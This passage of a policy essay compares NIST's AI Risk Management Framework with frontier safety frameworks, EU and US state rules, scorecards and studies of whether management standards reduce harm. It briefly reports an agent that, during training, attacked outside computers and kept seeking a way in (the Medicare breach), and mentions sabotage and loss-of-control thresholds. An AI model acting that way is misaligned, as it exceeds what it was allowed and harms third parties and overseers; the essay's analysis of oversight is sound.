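A careful reading of NIST's advice probably wouldn't have led to low priority for OpenAI's model. OpenAI was training it on the kinds of questions people ask, so it was hardly designed to interact only with other computers. NIST's example of non-sensitive data is data collected from the physical environment, whereas language models usually learn from enormous text collections. These often include personal information, which NIST gives as a reason for higher priority. The advice also concerns only initial priority.

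The advice still focuses on the wrong source of danger. The agent was dangerous because it could act on the open internet with few restrictions and kept looking for a way in after failing elsewhere. It would be better to ask what a system can reach and change.

The core has a related gap. Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring a system's behaviour in production, and Manage 4.1 calls for post-deployment monitoring plans, so an organisation could meet both without monitoring a training run. Other outcomes, such as the one on security, could prompt it to monitor training, but none specifically mentions a model that attacks someone else's computers during training.

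### Four years at version 1.0

NIST could have corrected some of this by now. It published the AI RMF in January 2023 with a numbering system that allowed for minor revisions, such as a version 1.1, but almost four years later it has not issued one. Models change much faster. According to NIST, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later.

The same agency has repeatedly revised a more technical document, its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which classifies attacks on AI systems and defences against them.

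| NIST document | Scope | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | All AI risks | January 2023; revision under way |
| Adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Attacks on AI systems | January 2024 and March 2025; new draft in November 2026 |
| AI 800-1 | Deliberate misuse of very capable models | Drafts in July 2024 and January 2025; no final version |

The new draft of the taxonomy focuses on agents. NIST (2026) has added a separate index of attacks on them and is taking comments until 18 December. The taxonomy sorts attacks by criteria that include the stage of the system's life cycle and the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

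NIST also began an agent standards initiative in early 2026, which it says aims for agents that act securely for their users and work with each other. It is developing security control overlays, which adapt the controls in its cybersecurity catalogue, SP 800-53, to particular uses of AI. Two of the five uses it proposed in August 2025 were single agents and groups of agents.

Breadth can't be the whole reason the AI RMF has been slow to change, because AI 800-1, a narrow document from the same agency, has also stalled, remaining a draft for more than two years. Breadth may still contribute. More people have a stake in a document about every risk, so revising it requires more consultation and attracts more political attention, as the deletions ordered in 2025 show.

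A general text also needs fewer changes. An instruction to evaluate a system's security applies to an agent in 2026 as well as it applied to a chatbot in 2022, but a list of attacks is out of date as soon as someone invents a new one. Stability also has some value for people who build on the text. Barrett and colleagues based their profile on the AI RMF's numbering, and a company that has organised its records around the 72 outcomes would have to redo them if NIST rearranged the core every year.

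This defence works for most of the core but not for the advice on initial priorities, which depends on a guess about which systems are dangerous. NIST could revise those few sentences without changing the numbering. It has not released even a version 1.1, and this looks more like a lack of effort or willingness than a necessary result of the framework's breadth.

A frequently revised document can still cover the wrong problem. The taxonomy's new draft came out almost five months after the Medicare breach in Australia, but it covers attacks on agents, and in that breach the agent was the attacker. NIST's key practices for incident readiness and response in training and evaluation, which its centre for AI standards announced in the autumn of 2026, are more relevant.

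### What a proof can say about updating

In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. In 1931 Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can list it, some true statements can't be proved from it. Adding one of those statements as an axiom still leaves others unprovable.

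A simpler, related argument shows why this matters for security. Suppose a company has a checker that can always tell whether a program will do harm. An attacker writes a program that runs the checker on its own code, does harm if the answer is "safe" and stops if the answer is "harmful". Either answer is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

That rules out a perfect checker, but a useful one is still possible. A cautious checker could block every program it can't verify, including this one, though it would also block many harmless programs. The argument applies equally to next month's improved checker, so a company can't conclude from logic alone that updating makes a system safer. It needs evidence about how quickly attackers find gaps and how quickly it can close them.

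Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers take 60 days on average to find a way past a system's defences, with the same chance of success each day, and that every update closes any gap they have found. A company that updates once a year would be exposed about 84% of the time, compared with about 21% for monthly updates and about 6% for weekly ones. If attackers needed ten years on average, yearly updates would leave the company exposed only about 5% of the time.

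The 60 days and the ten years don't follow from Gödel's logic. The logic also doesn't determine how often NIST should revise the AI RMF, since a company can update its defences every week under a framework that stays the same for years. Govern 1.5 of the AI RMF already calls for ongoing monitoring and periodic review, and lets each organisation decide how often to review. NIST has since collected practices and open problems in monitoring deployed systems in a separate report, AI 800-4.

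The calculation assumes that the company knows which gap to close. OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the Medicare breach, and weekly updates would have done little to fix a flaw that nobody had noticed.

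## Narrower safety frameworks for the most capable models

Frontier safety frameworks are the main alternative to a broad framework. Each developer writes one for its own most capable models and covers only a few severe risks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, about eight months after NIST published the AI RMF. By late May 2026, Anthropic's framework was on its eighth version, while the AI RMF was still on version 1.0. If the AI RMF is vague because it is broad, frontier safety frameworks should be much more precise.

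### From threshold to safeguard

A frontier safety framework consists mostly of conditional promises. For biological weapons, the developer first sets a capability threshold, which is an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving novices substantial help to make such a weapon. The developer tests its models for that ability during training and before release. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer must have safeguards in place, usually filters against misuse and security against theft of the model. Under a strict framework, a developer that can't build the safeguards in time stops developing or releasing the model until it can.

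The trigger is what the model can do, so the developer can apply this method without knowing who its customers will be. The method also sets a limit and specifies what happens when a model reaches it, both of which the AI RMF leaves to each organisation. But a capability threshold such as "substantial help for novices" does not define how much risk is acceptable. To link the threshold to a risk tolerance, the developer has to argue that a model with this ability and these safeguards will cause harm rarely enough.

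Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company had revised it three more times by 26 May. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the commitments in version 3.0 that Anthropic promised to keep regardless of what its competitors do.

| Risk | Threshold | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Model reaches set levels of ability | Keep at least the "ASL-3" protections: filters, access controls and security |
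| Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive assets | Model could manipulate how its successors are trained or deployed | Describe the model's capabilities and how Anthropic monitors it |
| Automated AI research | Model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue the relevant goals in a public safety roadmap |

Only the promise about weapons names particular safeguards. ASL-3 is one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards as models become more capable. To meet it, the company developed classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says its policy prompted this work and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. Anthropic has an interest in praising its own policy, but it admits several failures in the same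 post. If its account is right, a written threshold led to a new technical safeguard.

The tests have worked less well. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either.

A quiz can be useful while models fail it but provide little evidence of danger once they pass. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the quiz 99% of the time and a harmless one 80% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.6%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 12%. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

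### A code with a thousand participants

One company can write a focused policy because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a better test of whether a large group can do the same. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024, including model developers, companies that build on the models, academics and civil society groups (European Commission, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024). Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code and published three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025. The Commission counted more than 1,000 stakeholders who had given input (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

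The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list.

That chapter concerns only the most advanced models, and its chairs assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The text, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

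- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each of these, the signatory defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must leave a safety margin, and it may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

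Normally by the time the model goes on sale, the company also sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It includes the results of the relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test.

Some of the requirements state amounts of money or time that are specific enough to check. A company's security must guard against groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A company must also send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at least 29 days after documenting the Medicare breach. If Australia had had the same rule and the breach had counted as serious,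 the email would have been at least 24 days late.

### What the Code shows about participation

So wide participation can produce specific measures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's minimum standard far beyond current industry practice. NIST also consulted widely, but the core of its framework has nothing as specific as a five-day deadline.

But the EU's drafters had advantages that NIST lacked in 2022. The AI Act had already set their subject, and by 2025 they could borrow from several companies' frameworks. Only thirteen people wrote the text, so participants could object to a sentence but not block it.

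The third draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice moved risks to fundamental rights, along with child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images, to an optional list. Civil society groups protested this change in a joint letter, Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). According to Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, the drafters explained that developers can't know every later use of a model, so the companies that build on it should be responsible for applications that infringe people's rights.

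The final text is a compromise. Signatories must consider discrimination, privacy, public mental health and other risks when they draw up their initial list of risks. They then examine whether each risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, affects the EU market significantly and can spread at scale. Discrimination could easily fail the first condition, because much weaker models also discriminate.

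The experts narrowed the draft despite strong opposition, so the short list wasn't a consensus. NIST, by contrast, had set out to write a consensus-driven framework. Access to the experts was also unequal. Model developers had their own workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* criticised a closed-door process with industry. Industry groups complained too, mostly that the Code was too restrictive, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

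The Code is also less specific about how much risk is acceptable. Each signatory sets its own tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that this gives companies considerable discretion. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains that the AI Office must enforce rules partly according to the companies' own criteria, and wants a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, such as when to stop testing, so that outsiders can see those choices even if companies remain free to make them.

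Unlike NIST, the Commission can demand explanations and act on them. Its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

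### California and New York

Two American states have made frontier safety frameworks compulsory for large developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) describes four main duties for developers: publish a framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

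A large developer's framework must also describe how the developer approaches national and international standards, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*. The developer could cite the AI RMF there, so a broad framework can contribute to a narrow one.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish frameworks and follow them, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026) explains. The amended Act also goes further than California's law in some areas, including ownership disclosure, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

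When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The bill already focused on the largest models, but this narrow scope had not made its requirements precise.

Both laws leave most of the technical decisions to developers. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives companies an incentive to make few definite promises.

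California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for a large company. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million, or 600 times as much. New York's legislators reduced their maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### Campos's objections and the end of the pause promise

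In 2023 Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management at SaferAI, argued that company scaling policies fell short of ordinary risk management because they set capability thresholds without first deciding how much harm was acceptable and at what probability. One example threshold referred to the majority of people with a life sciences degree being able to make a biological weapon. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only a tenth of them could.

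Campos also objected that the policies had no systematic way to find risks that nobody had listed. Engineers at Chernobyl, for example, had not thought their accident possible. The third complaint was about what Campos called a "white knight clause", which lets a company continue if it believes a more dangerous competitor would otherwise get ahead, and every company can think of itself as the responsible one.

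Campos, one of the sharpest critics of narrow frameworks, was worried about catastrophe and wanted a broader foundation. The proposal was to start from general risk management, including existing international standards, and use the best parts of company policies to fill in the details. Campos considered the international standards insufficient but thought they had the right basic steps.

Anthropic has since answered some of this criticism. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall level of risk as well as what its models can do. Campos had complained that Anthropic dismissed the danger of a misaligned model as speculative in its first policy, and version 3.0 of the policy has a threshold for sabotage.

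Anthropic moved in the opposite direction on competitors. The first version let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause and turned some of the stricter commitments, including security against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry.

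Anthropic gives three reasons for the change: its tests were too ambiguous to persuade others, governments had become less interested in regulation, and some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement. It also argues that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers could end up ahead.

Whether that last argument is right depends on how competitors would respond. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, so the combined chance is about 4.9%. If one pauses and the others don't change, the combined chance falls to about 3.9%. But if the other four hurry to take its customers and each one's risk rises to 1.3%, the combined chance is about 5.1%, which is higher than with no pause. In this example, the pause reduces the combined risk only if each competitor's risk rises by less than about a quarter.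 Testing Anthropic's own models can't show how much competitors' risk would rise.

Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and that its escape clause had always made the promise conditional. They argue that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use its decision as an excuse.

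They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy created a bad incentive. If crossing a threshold triggers a costly safeguard or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed it. Conditional promises generally have this weakness when the company that makes them also runs the tests. Stricter consequences make the promise more valuable, but they also give the company less reason to measure honestly, unless someone independent runs the tests. Anthropic's new policy provides for outside review of Risk Reports only in limited circumstances.

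### How the frameworks score

Campos and colleagues at SaferAI later turned these criticisms into a scorecard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for firm commitments than for phrases like "may consider", and two other researchers reviewed all the scores.

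| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if, for each criterion, it copied the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

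Two of Campos's objections from 2023 still applied. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and none scored above 10% on looking for new kinds of risk. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking more than 99% of attempts to bypass them.

The best provisions were strongest in governance and weakest in analysing and evaluating risks, the area that includes thresholds. If a narrow focus were enough to make frameworks technically precise, we would expect the reverse. Companies can copy the audit committees that banks use, but nobody has yet worked out how to calculate the risk from a model that might help with a biological weapon, and narrowing a framework can't solve that problem.

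The benchmark behind these scores is deliberately ambitious and comes from earlier work by Campos, so a low score partly reflects how far a company's approach differs from Campos's. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from before the company dropped its promise to pause. A low score also doesn't imply that the AI RMF would do better, since the AI RMF sets no tolerances.

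The scores also measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Developers can also remove thresholds they set themselves. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of cyber skills. The final framework, published that August, omitted these thresholds, though the study doesn't establish why.

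### Harm to one user at a time

On 14 October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

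A framework for catastrophes isn't designed to catch these harms, even if every allegation is true. The SaferAI study found that most companies monitor only two to four kinds of risk, usually chosen from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, so one person's suicide falls far below its threshold.

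Many small harms can still add up to a large one. If a chatbot had 500 million users and contributed to one death a year for every million of them, it would contribute to 2,000 deaths in four years, perhaps without any single event that looked like a catastrophe. Testing for dangerous capabilities might not reveal the problem, because a chatbot doesn't need rare scientific skill to encourage a delusion.

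The EU's Code covers part of this. Signatories must report a death within ten days of learning that their model contributed to it, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within fifteen. They must also consider risks to public mental health at the start. But reporting comes after the harm, and a company could still decide that these risks aren't specific to its most advanced capabilities.

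The AI RMF covers more, since its definition of safety includes danger to anyone's life or health. A company that followed it carefully would have had to consider vulnerable users, but it would still have had to work out how to test long conversations with them and how many bad answers were too many. The lawsuits are therefore evidence of what a narrow framework can miss, but they don't show that a broad one would have prevented the harm. OpenAI could also deal with these risks under other policies, and it says it has protections for younger users.

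Some legislators have proposed two focused plans instead of one broad framework. According to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, bills introduced in Illinois, Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska would require a public safety plan and a separate child protection plan. The bills would cover chatbot providers as well as frontier developers. Each plan could have its own tests and limits, and specialists in biological weapons wouldn't have to write rules about teenagers' conversations with chatbots, but separate plans work only for harms that legislators have already noticed.

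A narrow framework gives a developer a definite trigger for action, and Anthropic's classifiers suggest that this can lead to real technical work. But the developer loses sight of harms outside the framework's short list, and still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether to keep its promises when competitors don't. Companies that build the most capable models therefore need both a narrow framework for possible catastrophes and a broader one to find the harms it leaves out. A bank with a loan model needs only the broader one.

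## Whether following a framework reduces risk

A bank's board can adopt the AI RMF in an afternoon by passing a resolution. Over the next year, staff may write policies, set up a committee and list every AI system the bank uses. All of these governance activities lower risk only if someone then changes a model, or how people use it, so that harm becomes less likely or less severe.

Suppose a bank adopts a risk framework, and its risk committee learns that loan officers accept an AI model's refusals without opening the applicant's file. Recording this in a risk register doesn't by itself reduce the risk. If the head of lending then makes officers read the file before every refusal, and the share of creditworthy applicants wrongly refused falls from 5% to 4%, the bank has reduced a risk. The framework may not have caused the improvement, because the head of lending might have noticed the problem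 anyway. A fair test would compare the bank with similar banks that didn't use the framework.

### A simulated lender

The most detailed study of the AI RMF in use is a simulation. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, had the language model GPT-5.5 play four people at a lender: a top executive, an executive in charge of one line of business, a middle manager, and the owner of an AI system. Each of them dealt with two systems. One was a conventional model that scores the risk of a loan, and the other was an assistant, built on a language model, that helps underwriters assess applications. There were three hard cases:

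- A: the lender turns down a borderline applicant with a weak justification;
- B: lending patterns seem to disadvantage a legally protected group, and nobody knows why or who is accountable;
- C: staff rely on the system too much, and their use of it drifts away from its intended purpose.

GPT-5.5 answered each of the 24 combinations five times, for 120 responses. Every prompt supplied the AI RMF and asked for a plan, including who had the authority to act and how the plan would affect risk. A language model then scored each response against a fixed rubric.

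Policies, dashboards and committees counted only as activity under the rubric. A response showed governance value if the activity would help the lender notice problems, assign responsibility, make decisions or correct mistakes. To show risk reduction as well, the response had to describe a concrete way that harm would become less likely or less severe.

The scoring model also scored four steps from 0 to 2: turning the framework into work for that role, saying who is responsible for what, making the results useful to people at other levels, and getting those results to someone who can act on them. Only the lowest of the four scores counted, so excellent documentation couldn't make up for having no one who could act on the results.

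All 120 responses got full marks for the first two steps. The other two depended heavily on seniority, as did governance value:

| Role (30 responses each) | Useful to other levels | Connected to authority | Governance value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top executive | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Line executive | 23 | 19 | 18 |
| Middle manager | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| System owner | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Simons and Broniatowski point to executives' power to suspend a system or pay to fix it, and don't conclude that executives reason better. The people closest to the system may see the trouble first but lack that power. This is plausible, but the simulation could hardly have shown anything else, because the prompt gave the model a junior role and responses lost points under the rubric if they didn't reach someone senior.

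The type of system mattered too:

| System and case (20 responses each) | Framework fits fully | Governance value | Plausible risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model, A: weak justification | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Credit model, B: apparent disparity | 20 | 13 | 8 |
| Credit model, C: drift and overreliance | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Assistant, A: weak justification | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Assistant, B: apparent disparity | 8 | 15 | 4 |
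| Assistant, C: drift and overreliance | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| All 120 responses | 93 | 57 | 22 |

The framework fits a system fully if the lender can say what the system is for, if people still use it for that purpose, and if the lender can see and correct the risk at the points it monitors. With a credit model, staff can intervene at the scores, thresholds and validation results. An AI assistant influences what underwriters notice and how they write up their reasons, so part of the risk lies in their habits.

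Governance value was about equally common for the two systems, appearing in 27 of 60 responses for the credit model and 30 of 60 for the assistant. Plausible risk reduction was more common for the credit model, with 17 responses compared with 5 for the assistant. Nineteen responses about the assistant had governance value but an incomplete fit, and none of those got full marks for reducing risk. A good fit wasn't enough either, because in the overreliance case 16 of 20 responses about the assistant had a complete fit, but none of the 20 had a convincing way to reduce the risk.

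Simulated staff and automated scoring can't show what real organisations do. Simons and Broniatowski say they aren't trying to predict that, and they describe their scoring as a diagnostic tool that still needs validation. The difference between 17 and 5 is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but it applies only to what GPT-5.5 writes in reply to these prompts, and five answers to one prompt can't be treated as results from five separate banks.

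The rubric defines risk reduction as a further step beyond governance value, which also helps explain why none of the 63 responses that fell short on governance value got full marks for risk reduction.

Simons and Broniatowski call the test conservative, because the simulated staff knew their organisation unusually well. But the test was harsher than real life in another respect, because each character wrote a single response and got no reply, whereas a real manager can phone an executive, get a question back and try again.

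The study's biggest gap is that every prompt included the AI RMF. Without a group of prompts that left it out, the study can't show whether the framework helped, because GPT-5.5 might have written equally good plans from general knowledge. Adding that group would have taken little extra effort. NIST helps fund the institute that supported the study, though the results are not favorable to NIST.

The simulation offers a good hypothesis to test at real lenders. A researcher could track warnings as they pass from the people who run a system to the executives, and count how many get a decision in return.

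### What companies report

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey of business leaders in which 33% of organisations named the AI RMF as an influence on their decisions about responsible AI, compared with 36% for ISO/IEC 42001 and 60% for the EU's data protection law. An organisation could name the AI RMF whether it runs a full programme or has one manager who read the summary, so the share that follows the framework is probably well below a third. Simons and Broniatowski cite earlier work by Kolo that also suggests a gap between knowing about the framework and adopting it.

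The consultancy McKinsey ran the survey with Stanford. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that the sample covered about 500 organisations and that respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment. It gives no response rate. A company with nobody in such a job could hardly have taken part, so the survey probably overstates how common governance is.

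Only 11% of organisations in the Stanford survey had no responsible-AI policies. ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, polled more than 3,400 professionals and found that 25% of organisations had no active AI policy. The questions weren't identical, but some of the difference is likely due to who answered.

None of this evidence measures harm directly. The Stanford survey comes closest because it asked companies what effect their responsible-AI policies had, and 25% of respondents said the number of incidents had fallen, up from 17% a year earlier. But only 8% of organisations reported any AI incidents in each year, so many of the 25% must have been relying on impressions or counting problems too small to report as incidents. Among organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

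Organisations also don't always act on the risks they recognise. In the same survey, 44% considered unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, but only 29% were actively reducing it.

Companies may not know how to measure their own progress. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024 for its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). It found that 77% of their organisations were working on AI governance. The most common difficulty in reporting on that work was the lack of tangible metrics, named by 61%.

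Public incident counts don't show whether following a framework reduces risk. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, but if AI use doubled over the same period, incidents per use fell by more than a fifth. The count also depends on what journalists cover, and Stanford HAI notes that it leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) uses 1,123 incidents from this database and describes them as a sample of publicly visible failures. It starts from the premise that nobody yet knows whether accountability mechanisms work once an AI system has caused harm.

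No published study appears to compare harm at organisations that follow the AI RMF with harm at similar organisations that don't. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to assess how newer laws affect actual risk. They also cite a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

### Evidence from workplace safety

Researchers know more about older management standards, which also specify processes and leave the results to the organisation. The most useful comparison is OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace health and safety and the basis for today's ISO 45001. Companies must pass an outside audit to be certified, and researchers can count injuries.

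*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification to a safety management standard, so simply comparing certified and uncertified workplaces would have overstated the benefit of certification.

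To deal with this, the study matched certified sites with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injury rates changed over time. Suppose injuries fall from 5 to 3 per hundred workers at certified sites, and from 5 to 4 at their matches. The extra fall of 1 is then attributed to certification. On the real data, the study estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%. That estimate could still be too high if, for example, sites tended to hire a keen safety manager in the same year that they applied, because the manager's effect would be counted as part of the certificate's.

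*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used interviews with managers at 5,147 companies in Spain, of which 1,898 had the certificate. The study did not match certified companies with similar uncertified ones.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

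The certified companies had fewer minor and serious accidents, but neither difference was statistically significant. Their death rate was about thirteen times that of uncertified companies, and this difference was significant. The certificate almost certainly didn't cause it. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found that certification is more common in sectors with more accidents, and a certified construction company will have more fatal accidents than an uncertified accounting firm.

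The two studies seem to disagree about who gets certified, but both can be right if dangerous industries seek certificates more often and, within each industry, the safer sites do. Comparisons of AI companies would have the same problem, because those with the most elaborate AI governance often have the riskiest systems. A raw comparison could therefore make any framework look harmful.

Evidence on other standards is similar. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues describe Levine and Toffel's study of ISO 9001, the quality management standard, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Injury rates fell slightly at the companies that adopted it, although ISO 9001 isn't about safety. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also report that among 3,152 car-industry suppliers in North America, those required to report toxic releases were more likely to adopt ISO 14001, the environmental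 standard. That is evidence about which companies adopt the standard, but it provides little evidence about whether the standard reduces pollution.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework would be the closest comparison, since it is also voluntary and comes from the same agency, but there seems to be no similar study of whether it prevents breaches. Such a study would be difficult because a company may not discover a breach, and a company that improves its monitoring may report more of them.

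The best design is an experiment, as in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024). Bangladesh's government had told factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers, and a group of American clothing companies enforced the rule among its suppliers. Boudreau arranged for the group to do so at 41 of 84 garment factories, chosen at random, so the two sets of factories should have been alike in everything else.

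Compliance with the law improved, and indicators of safety, such as the physical state of the factory and workers' awareness of hazards, improved by a small but statistically significant amount. Boudreau found no harm to wages, employment or productivity. But the gains came from the better-managed factories. The badly managed ones became no safer, and their workers grew less satisfied with their jobs.

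### How far this carries over to AI

These studies suggest that management standards are more than paperwork. A 20% reduction in injuries is worth having, and a bank that has never listed its AI systems may have easy improvements available, much as a factory does. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that safety improved at 211 American manufacturers after certification. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part spread quickly to others. Many AI systems are also complex and tightly coupled, which gives some reason for optimism.

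One reason to expect less from the AI RMF is its lack of enforcement. OHSAS 18001 had an auditor to enforce it and the Bangladeshi committees had a powerful customer, but the AI RMF has neither. The injury studies are more relevant to ISO/IEC 42001, which does involve audits.

Factory managers also usually know how to fix the hazards they find. If a worker loses a finger in a press, the remedy is a guard on the press. A committee that discovers its underwriters rely too heavily on an AI assistant may have no equivalent remedy, as happened in the simulation.

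The third problem is a lack of feedback. Workplace injuries are hard to overlook, but a bank seldom learns that it wrongly refused someone a loan, because it never sees whether that person would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of the applicants its model rejects, but few banks will want to do that.

Even with good feedback, a study of AI incidents would have to be large. Suppose 8% of organisations have an incident each year, as in the Stanford survey, and the AI RMF reduces this by a fifth, to 6.4%. Using the same approximation as for the size of an uplift study, researchers would need about 4,100 organisations that follow the framework and 4,100 that don't, whereas McKinsey reached about 500 in total.

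Outcome data cannot realistically show that any framework prevents AI catastrophes. If each company's yearly chance of causing one is 0.0001, detecting a one-fifth reduction within a year would take about 3.5 million companies in each group. The evidence will have to come from testing individual safeguards and checking whether companies use them.

### Adopting a framework for appearances

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them to. The structure brings legitimacy, and managers keep it separate from the daily work to avoid disruption. A hospital might appoint an AI ethics board to satisfy its trustees but never ask it to review a purchase. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, since the board's members may work hard on principles that the purchasing staff never read.

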